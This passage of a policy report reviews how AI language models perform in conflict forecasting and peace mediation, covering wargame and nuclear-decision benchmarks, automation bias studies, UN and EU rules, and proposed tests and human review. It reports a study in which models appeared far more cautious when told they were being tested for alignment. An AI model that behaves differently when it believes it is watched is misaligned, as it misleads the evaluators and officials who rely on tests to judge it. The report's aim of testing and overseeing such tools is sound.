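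The high rate of nuclear use reflects the scenarios as well as the models. The games had winners and losers, and in one scenario the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage. No human players faced the same scenarios.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, varying the countries and wording, and asked each question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of the time. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended actual use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

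The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. An adviser who asks only once cannot tell whether the model would give the opposite advice if asked again.

The models' choices varied by country in both CSIS benchmarks. In 2025 the models tended to recommend more force to the United States and Britain than to Russia and China. In 2026 they chose nuclear options least often for the United States (10%) and most often for North Korea (31%). The two results may not conflict, because a country with a strong conventional army has less need to make nuclear threats. For that reason, Jensen and colleagues decline to call such differences bias.

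### How one sentence can change the advice

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7, but it was 7.3 when the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values". Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 models without that sentence, and on only eight with it. A ministry that evaluates a model with an obvious safety test may therefore see more caution than its staff will get in everyday use.

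Language had an even larger effect in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. The prompt stressed winning and didn't mention civilians or ethics. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. Five of the nine models recommended launching most of the time in every language.

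Language can change a chatbot's advice as well as the death tolls it gives. Japanese made several models more cautious, but other languages could make them less cautious. When its side was already winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs and all French and Portuguese runs. In the same situation, instructing Claude Sonnet to write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%.

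Prompts can also reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the neutral version of the 2024 wargame with Mistral 7B. Telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before each move cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, cut the score by up to 48%.

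| What changed | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to consider de-escalation (Elbaum and Panter) | Score of 6.37 | 2.76 |
| Temperature from 1.0 to 0.01 (Elbaum and Panter) | Score of 6.37 | 3.33 |
| A sentence about alignment testing (Chupilkin) | Willingness of 20.7 | 7.3 |
| Japanese instead of English, Claude Sonnet, level game (Touchent) | 93% launches | 17% |
| North Korea instead of the United States (Jensen and colleagues, 2026) | 10% nuclear options | 31% |

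Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that the escalation in these games isn't a fixed property of the models. But they call Mistral 7B a hard test because they expected it to escalate more than the models in the original study, even though its starting score of 6.37 was below those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The instruction also asked for exactly the behavior that scores well. A user who wants arguments for an attack can write a different instruction, and probably won't regard the result as an error.

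### A head of state and a mediator's adviser

In these war games, a model playing a president can order an attack and is usually prompted to protect one country or advance its interests. A mediator has no army and needs terms that both sides will accept. The rates of nuclear use in the games therefore can't be taken as the rate at which a chatbot would give a mediator warlike advice.

The answer format also matters. In a small check, Jensen and colleagues (2026) let the models reject the listed options and propose their own. In the arms control scenarios, 14 of 24 answers did so, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Mediators work mostly with conditional offers, which the main benchmark did not include as an option.

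A briefing written by a language model is more likely to do harm through its wording or omissions than through an explicit recommendation. It might describe a routine troop rotation as preparation for an offensive, or leave out the only hint that a commander was ready to talk. Multiple-choice tests can't detect either mistake.

The simulations do apply directly to one use in mediation, asking a model to play a party and predict its response. Payne's simulated leaders never conceded anything, so a mediator who relied on similar ones might wrongly decide that a concession was impossible and never propose it. Lamparth and colleagues' simulated teams behaved alike whatever their members' personalities, which is a serious flaw if the mediator needs to predict how one particular general will react. The simulated parties in SoCRATES did move closer together with a good mediator, so how much a model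 compromises seems to depend heavily on the role it is given.

### Do officials follow the machine?

Rivera and colleagues think a model that advises is probably safer than one that acts, but they warn that busy decision-makers could start approving its proposals with little thought. Experiments on automation bias have tested part of this concern, with mixed results.

Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. In the first experiment, 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment had the same result, as did the third, which tested public officials. Participants could still have trusted the algorithm and the expert equally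 but too much, so the results don't show that they judged the advice well.

In the second experiment, people were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. This finding may matter more in a conflict, because an analyst who already distrusts one armed group might likewise accept a summary that blames it and question one that blames the army. The officials in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over welfare benefits had made the officials more alert to discrimination by algorithms.

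Results from a military setting are less reassuring. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who made judgements in an imagined military task with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, but this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be. These findings suggest that the risk of over-reliance is greatest among officials with a little experience of AI, such as those who have used a chatbot for a few months and found it helpful.

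Most of these respondents were members of the public. A later experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with respondents from the earlier survey. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest that training against automation bias could be effective, but that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the American military.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. They examine accidents involving Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, reports automation bias in a survey experiment modelled on Petrov's situation, with an AI system supplying the warning.

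The Dutch and nine-country experiments tested reliance on an algorithm's judgement, so they are only indirect evidence about mediators using a chatbot, which can argue fluently and answer follow-up questions. A chatbot's explanation could help a mediator notice a weak conclusion or make that conclusion more convincing. Researchers could test which is more common by planting an error in briefings given to mediators and varying whether the briefings include an explanation of the reasoning.

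### A mediator discredited by a tool's error

A wrong output can escalate a conflict even when the mediator distrusts the language model. Suppose a mediator's office uses a model to translate a proposal, and the translation refers to a disputed town by a name that only one side uses. The mediator corrects the mistake within the hour, but by then a commander who never wanted the talks has a copy and can tell his fighters that the mediator has taken the enemy's side.

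The damage an error does depends little on its size. A wrong date in a ceasefire text might be harmless if both sides trust the mediator, while a clumsy phrase could end the process if one side is looking for a way out. Human translators make the same mistakes, but they can apologise and explain, and the parties may know them. A mediator who blames software has to admit using it, and the parties may then wonder what else it has written and who else has read their notes.

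A party could also fake an error. If people know that the mediator's office uses a chatbot, a forged summary with a few false concessions would be believable, and the office might have to reveal confidential records to disprove it.

Fighting doesn't always resume when talks lose their mediator. The parties may accept a replacement, or keep a truce because both would lose too much by breaking it. The danger is greatest when the mediator is their only channel of communication, because neither side will then have a way to explain the next border incident to the other.

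Researchers could test whether a chatbot's mistake damages trust in a mediator more than a human colleague's does. They could run a mediated negotiation with several groups, reveal an identical mistake to each, and tell half the groups that the mediator's colleague had made it and the other half that a chatbot had. They could then compare the share of each half that asked for a new mediator.

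## Who oversees these tools, and what checks they need

No single authority oversees AI in conflict early warning or peace mediation. A UN official works under UN principles, a Finnish mediation group works under European law, and a teacher in Darfur using a chatbot is covered only by the company's terms of use. None of these rules requires anyone to test whether a forecast of war or a summary of peace talks is accurate enough to act on.

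### The UN's principles and procedures

In 2022 the heads of the UN's agencies endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. Each organisation has to turn them into working rules. After a series of webinars, the UN's staff college, UNSSC, concluded that there are plenty of ethical principles for AI, but that people working in conflicts need concrete practices. It also found that early warning and mediation support carry different risks, so general discussions of AI risk are of little help with either.

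The UN Department of Peace Operations' *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) has set the procedure for AI-generated pictures, video and sound since 1 June 2026. It bans realistic AI-generated images outside internal training and requires labels on other AI-generated content. It does not cover AI used for analysis or, with small exceptions, written text. Staff therefore need the head of mission's approval to make an AI cartoon of a protest, but this procedure does not require approval to circulate an AI summary of who shot at the protesters. A request for approval must cover the risks, why AI is necessary, how staff will limit the harm and who is responsible. These four questions would be equally suitable for AI summaries.

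The UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA) trains its officers to use generative AI for conflict analysis and briefings, in line with the UN's ethical guidance. Its resources for them also include a set of "exploratory prompts" from 2025. The department's resource lists include no rules on when an officer must check a model's summary against the original documents, or whether the parties must be told that a model was used. The recent guides on UN Peacemaker, its website for mediators, cover ceasefires, cyber operations and climate change, but not mediators' own use of AI. The department may have unpublished internal rules.

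Mediation organisations outside the UN set their own standards. Dialogue Action wrote in 2025 that the field had no ethical framework for AI. CMI's *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking* is one attempt to provide one. CMI commits to informed consent, to avoiding AI where something simpler would do, and to no longer using a tool once it stops helping peace. These commitments are voluntary and include no threshold for deciding when a tool has failed.

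### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is detailed but has little effect on these tools. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers a system built only for an intelligence service, but not one that serves both an army and an aid agency.

EU institutions must follow the EU AI Act, so it probably covers the early-warning system run by the European External Action Service. The Act exempts international organisations only when they cooperate with the EU on policing and justice. In practice, the UN's legal immunity matters more than this exemption, because it stops European regulators and courts from enforcing the Act against the UN.

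The strictest duties, such as accuracy requirements and human oversight, apply to systems that count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, policing and asylum decisions, but not conflict forecasting or peace mediation. A tool that rated the security risk posed by an individual refugee could be high-risk, but one that forecast how many people would flee a province would not.

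One entry on the list might cover peace mediation, but the argument for this looks weak. The entry includes tools that help judges interpret facts and law, and similar tools in "alternative dispute resolution" when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A peace agreement can have such effects. But the entry seems aimed at commercial and family disputes, and a model that summarises a delegation's speech isn't applying law to facts.

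The EU AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, its duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and most of its other provisions since 2 August 2026. The duties for uses the Act lists as high-risk were also due to start then, but the EU moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The delay makes little difference to tools that aren't on the list.

Some lighter duties do apply. Chatbot makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. An organisation that publishes AI-written text on a matter of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A confidential brief for a minister isn't published, so it needs no label. For a European group that runs consultations, the EU's older data protection law is probably a bigger constraint, because it treats political opinions and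 ethnic origin as sensitive data.

### What AI companies allow

A company's usage policy is part of its contract with the user. Under OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, users need the company's approval for national security or intelligence work, and human review for automated high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas. Anthropic announced in June 2024 that selected government agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, such as warning of military activity early enough for diplomacy to prevent it.

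AI companies' usage policies are designed to stop misuse. If a mediator uses a chatbot in good faith and gets a wrong answer, neither the mediator nor the company has broken a rule. The policies are also awkward to enforce, because the company may see the conversation but not what the mediator does with it, and suspending an account during talks could itself cause harm. Some models that anyone can download, such as Mistral 7B, have a licence with no restrictions on use.

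| Use | Rules that apply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| VIEWS, CAST and ConflictForecast | General law; no chatbot policy, because they use no language model | How accurate a forecast must be, and how governments may use it |
| UN digital consultations | UN principles and data protection policy | Tests of AI summaries and of defences against organised groups |
| UN officers' analysis and drafts | UN principles and rules on classified papers | When to check an output or disclose its origin |
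| Forecasts made only for defence or intelligence | National rules, often secret | Any outside check |
| Drafting by a delegation from outside the EU | Its own government's rules and the AI company's policy | What the other side may know |
| Advice to a local peacemaker from a free chatbot | The company's policy | Whether the advice is any good |

Local peacemakers who ask chatbots for advice have the least protection. None of the six chatbots in IFIT's 2026 test passed, yet no rule requires the companies to improve the advice or warn users. For the statistical systems, publishing their forecasts partly makes up for the lack of rules, because outsiders can score them.

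### The Security Council in 2026

The Security Council has repeatedly discussed AI but has not set rules for using it in early warning or mediation. At the end of 2025, four countries issued a statement calling for cooperation on emerging risks. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes the statement's careful wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

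On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict. A week later the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, a report from New York University, named five gaps:

1. The Council has no regular access to technical experts on AI risks.
2. It doesn't consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries.
3. Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
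4. It is unclear when AI could contribute to a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the finding that allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force.
5. The Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, including prevention and mediation.

A new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). It could help with the lack of expertise if it meets regularly and includes people who have tested these tools.

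The Council then held an open debate on 24 November. Secretary-General António Guterres called for independent oversight, accountability for AI companies, and common methods of evaluating the most advanced AI systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Much of the speech concerned weapons, nuclear command and disinformation, but *ONU expresa preocupación por efectos de IA en procesos de paz* (Arcia, 2026) also reports a warning that a manipulated voice message or video could derail a peace process. Guterres wanted direct lines of communication to prevent miscalculation, which would help with any false alarm, whatever its cause.

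The Center on International Cooperation recommends adapting what the UN Security Council already has, for example through recurring briefings and more attention to AI in country analysis. A dedicated AI body would need the agreement of the five permanent members, which it doesn't have. The recommendation seems realistic but limited, because a briefing doesn't oblige a UN mission to test its software. The Secretary-General could require such tests without waiting for the Council, since the UN Secretariat writes its own internal procedures, as the peacekeeping department did for images.

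### Testing a tool before people rely on it

Comparing a tool with a simple baseline would show whether it seems skilful only because of how it is scored. GPT-4o's escalation forecasts, for instance, did no better than always answering yes. The comparison can take an afternoon. An office that wants warnings of new wars should compare the tool's and the baseline's scores for countries that have been at peace.

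Reporting a tool's accuracy separately for areas with more and less media coverage would show whether it works mainly in places with many journalists. If a model is right about 90% of incidents in 80 well-covered districts and 50% in 20 poorly covered ones, with equal numbers of incidents in each district, its overall accuracy is 82%, which hides the poor results in the 20 districts. The places compared should have similar levels of violence, since that could also affect accuracy.

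The main obstacle to measuring how well a model forecasts conflict is the small number of onsets. If the model predicts about 50% of them, an office would need nearly 100 onsets to measure that recall to within ten percentage points, which could take decades to accumulate in countries with few reporters. The office could instead ask the model about past incidents that ACLED has already coded, which are far more numerous. That would test the accuracy of its answers about past events, but not its ability to forecast.

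Perturbation tests detect models that react to loaded wording or to the identity of the attacker, as some models did in Nigeria and Cameroon. An office could run one on 100 of its own reports by swapping the army and the rebels in each. A person has to choose the reports because some swaps won't make sense, such as those that give rebels fighter jets. Passing shows only that the model is consistent, since a model that called every event a battle would also pass.

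Atalan and colleagues recommend evaluations designed for mediation. A presentation published by UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's trade law commission, rates the evidence on AI in mediation as strong for administrative work but mixed for analysis and strategy, where the stakes are higher. An evaluation for peace talks could give a model invented transcripts in which a delegate makes a conditional offer, and count how often the model's summary keeps the condition. Other cases could test whether a translation uses a neutral name for a disputed town, or whether a summary keeps a demand that only displaced people made.

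Real mediation transcripts are confidential, and invented ones may make the tests easier. Retired mediators could write difficult cases, and keeping some cases secret would stop AI companies from training their models on the answers. Even if a model makes no mistakes on 100 offers, its true error rate could still be about 3%, which is too high for summarising a long peace plan unchecked. Offices would also have to repeat the tests when a company updates its model, because earlier results may not apply to the new version.

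Atalan and colleagues would pilot the scenario tool first, which is sensible because a poor scenario may waste only an hour of a team's discussion, while a poor translation may reach a commander before anyone notices the error.

### Records, hosting and audits

A record of sources helps analysts catch planted stories and see whether five articles all came from the same source. In an account of a panel on AI in conflict prevention, UNSSC stresses the need to know where data came from and to check the data against local context.

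Dialogue Action suggests that models cite the information they use. Somebody still has to read the sources, because a model can cite a real article that doesn't support its claim. The record of each answer should also include the date, the model version and the exact question, since small changes in wording can change the answer.

Openness can help manipulators. If an office publishes a list of the six local radio stations it relies on, an armed group knows which ones to pressure, and the list may also expose informants. The office could publish its method and past errors but keep the names of vulnerable sources internal. Secrecy can also hide weaknesses, since outsiders found several of the weaknesses in the studies of language models by reading published results.

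Secure hosting prevents leaks but doesn't make a tool's answers more accurate. The UN Department of Peace Operations cites Microsoft's Copilot as an example of a tool cleared for data up to "confidential". A commander's private hint at a concession could well belong in a higher UN category, "strictly confidential". Staff may also wrongly assume that a tool is accurate because it is approved for sensitive papers.

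CSIS wants NGOs, international organisations and foreign ministries to form partnerships to adopt language models securely. These partnerships would give small groups access to better models than they could run themselves. But a foreign ministry often has an interest in the conflict, and a mediator who stores notes on its servers may struggle to convince the other side that ministry staff don't read them. Storing the notes with an organisation that both parties accept, or encrypting them with keys that only the mediator holds, would reduce this problem.

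An audit of the prompts used in a real mediation would expose what each party said in private. Auditors could avoid most of this exposure by testing the same system with invented files. Such tests could show, for example, whether a paper for one delegation ever includes a fact from the other's folder, but they can't establish what happened in a particular negotiation.

### Human review and the parties' right to object

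If a named person signs off each output, at least one person has a reason to read it carefully. Sign-off also prevents people from blaming the algorithm, an excuse Guterres rejected in the November debate. The signature should cover a specific claim, such as "I have compared this summary with the recording", because a general approval is easy to give and proves very little.

The reviewer may defer to the model, although experiments on automation bias have had mixed results. One remedy is to have the reviewer write down a view before seeing the model's output. Another is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in a set of draft summaries, and the reviewer catches 12 of them along with nine genuine errors. If the genuine errors are about as hard to spot, there were probably about 15, and about six remain. The manager must remove the planted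 errors before sending out the summaries.

Reviewers also need to keep their skills. Dialogue Action warns that mediators may lose the ability to analyse and generate ideas if AI takes over those tasks. An office could have staff write some summaries without a model, which would also provide human work to compare with the model's. CSIS recommends training and operational rules for mediators. Both should include practice in finding a model's mistakes.

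Telling the parties about AI use lets them object before a mistake causes a scandal. Commercial mediation already has examples that peace mediators could follow. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) suggests uses for AI, subject to safeguards. The Singapore Mediation Centre's *SMC Prompt Engineering Guide for Mediators* (2026) includes a sample statement in which the mediator acknowledges possible errors, promises to assess outputs independently and invites questions about the tools.

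The American Arbitration Association's *2025 Future Dispute Resolution Conference Report* describes a panel's view that arbitral tribunals should disclose intended AI use at the outset and step back if the parties object. Routine uses would need less disclosure than those that shape legal reasoning.

In a war, requiring consent to the use of AI could give every party a veto, including one that wants to delay the talks. Routine work is also harder to separate from important work, since a translation can cause as much trouble as a draft clause. A mediator could ask for consent task by task and agree on a human alternative for each. If a party objected to AI translation, an interpreter could then take over and the meeting could continue. People who take part in a digital consultation should get the same information before they answer, including whether a model will summarise what they say.

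Letting people contest an output can catch mistakes that only someone on the ground would recognise. If ceasefire monitors blame a rebel unit for shelling a village, its commander may be able to show that the unit had left the area. The monitors would need a deadline for complaints, a person to check the original evidence, and a rule that corrections go to everyone who received the first version. The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only for certain decisions based on high-risk systems, so it wouldn't help here.

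Parties may contest every unfavourable finding. Limiting complaints to factual claims and publishing how many succeed would discourage this. A harder problem is that people can't challenge a forecast they don't know about. Villagers, for example, may lose an aid project without learning that a forecast was the reason. Publishing forecasts helps only if the agency also discloses that it used them.

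### Incident reports and organisations with few staff

Incident reports would let one organisation learn from another's mistakes. If a chatbot left out a condition attached to an offer in one set of talks, mediators elsewhere using the same model should know. Mediators currently have no obvious place to send such a report. The EU's reporting duties cover serious incidents with high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, and an error that a mediator caught in time would rarely qualify.

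Aviation crews have long been able to report near misses confidentially. Mediation is a much smaller field, so even an anonymous report about talks between "a government and two armed groups" could identify the talks. A trusted organisation could wait a year, combine several cases and publish only the type of error, the tool and the remedy. The Security Council's expert group might then have evidence to discuss, although voluntary reports wouldn't show how often the errors occur.

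All these checks take time, and a local group of three people can't run ten of them. Ready-made material can help a little. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a UN guide on AI and violent extremism that has checklists and risk-assessment templates for judging whether an institution can use AI responsibly. But completing a checklist doesn't test the tool, and the people filling it in may not know what the tool does badly.

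Larger organisations such as UN DPPA, CSIS or a university could test common models on mediation tasks in several languages and publish the failures in plain terms, so that each local group doesn't have to pay for its own tests. The local group would then only need to keep private notes out of public chatbots, ask the model for risks and missing facts before asking for advice, and have somebody who speaks the language check anything that goes to an armed party. If nobody has time for that check, the group should write the message itself.
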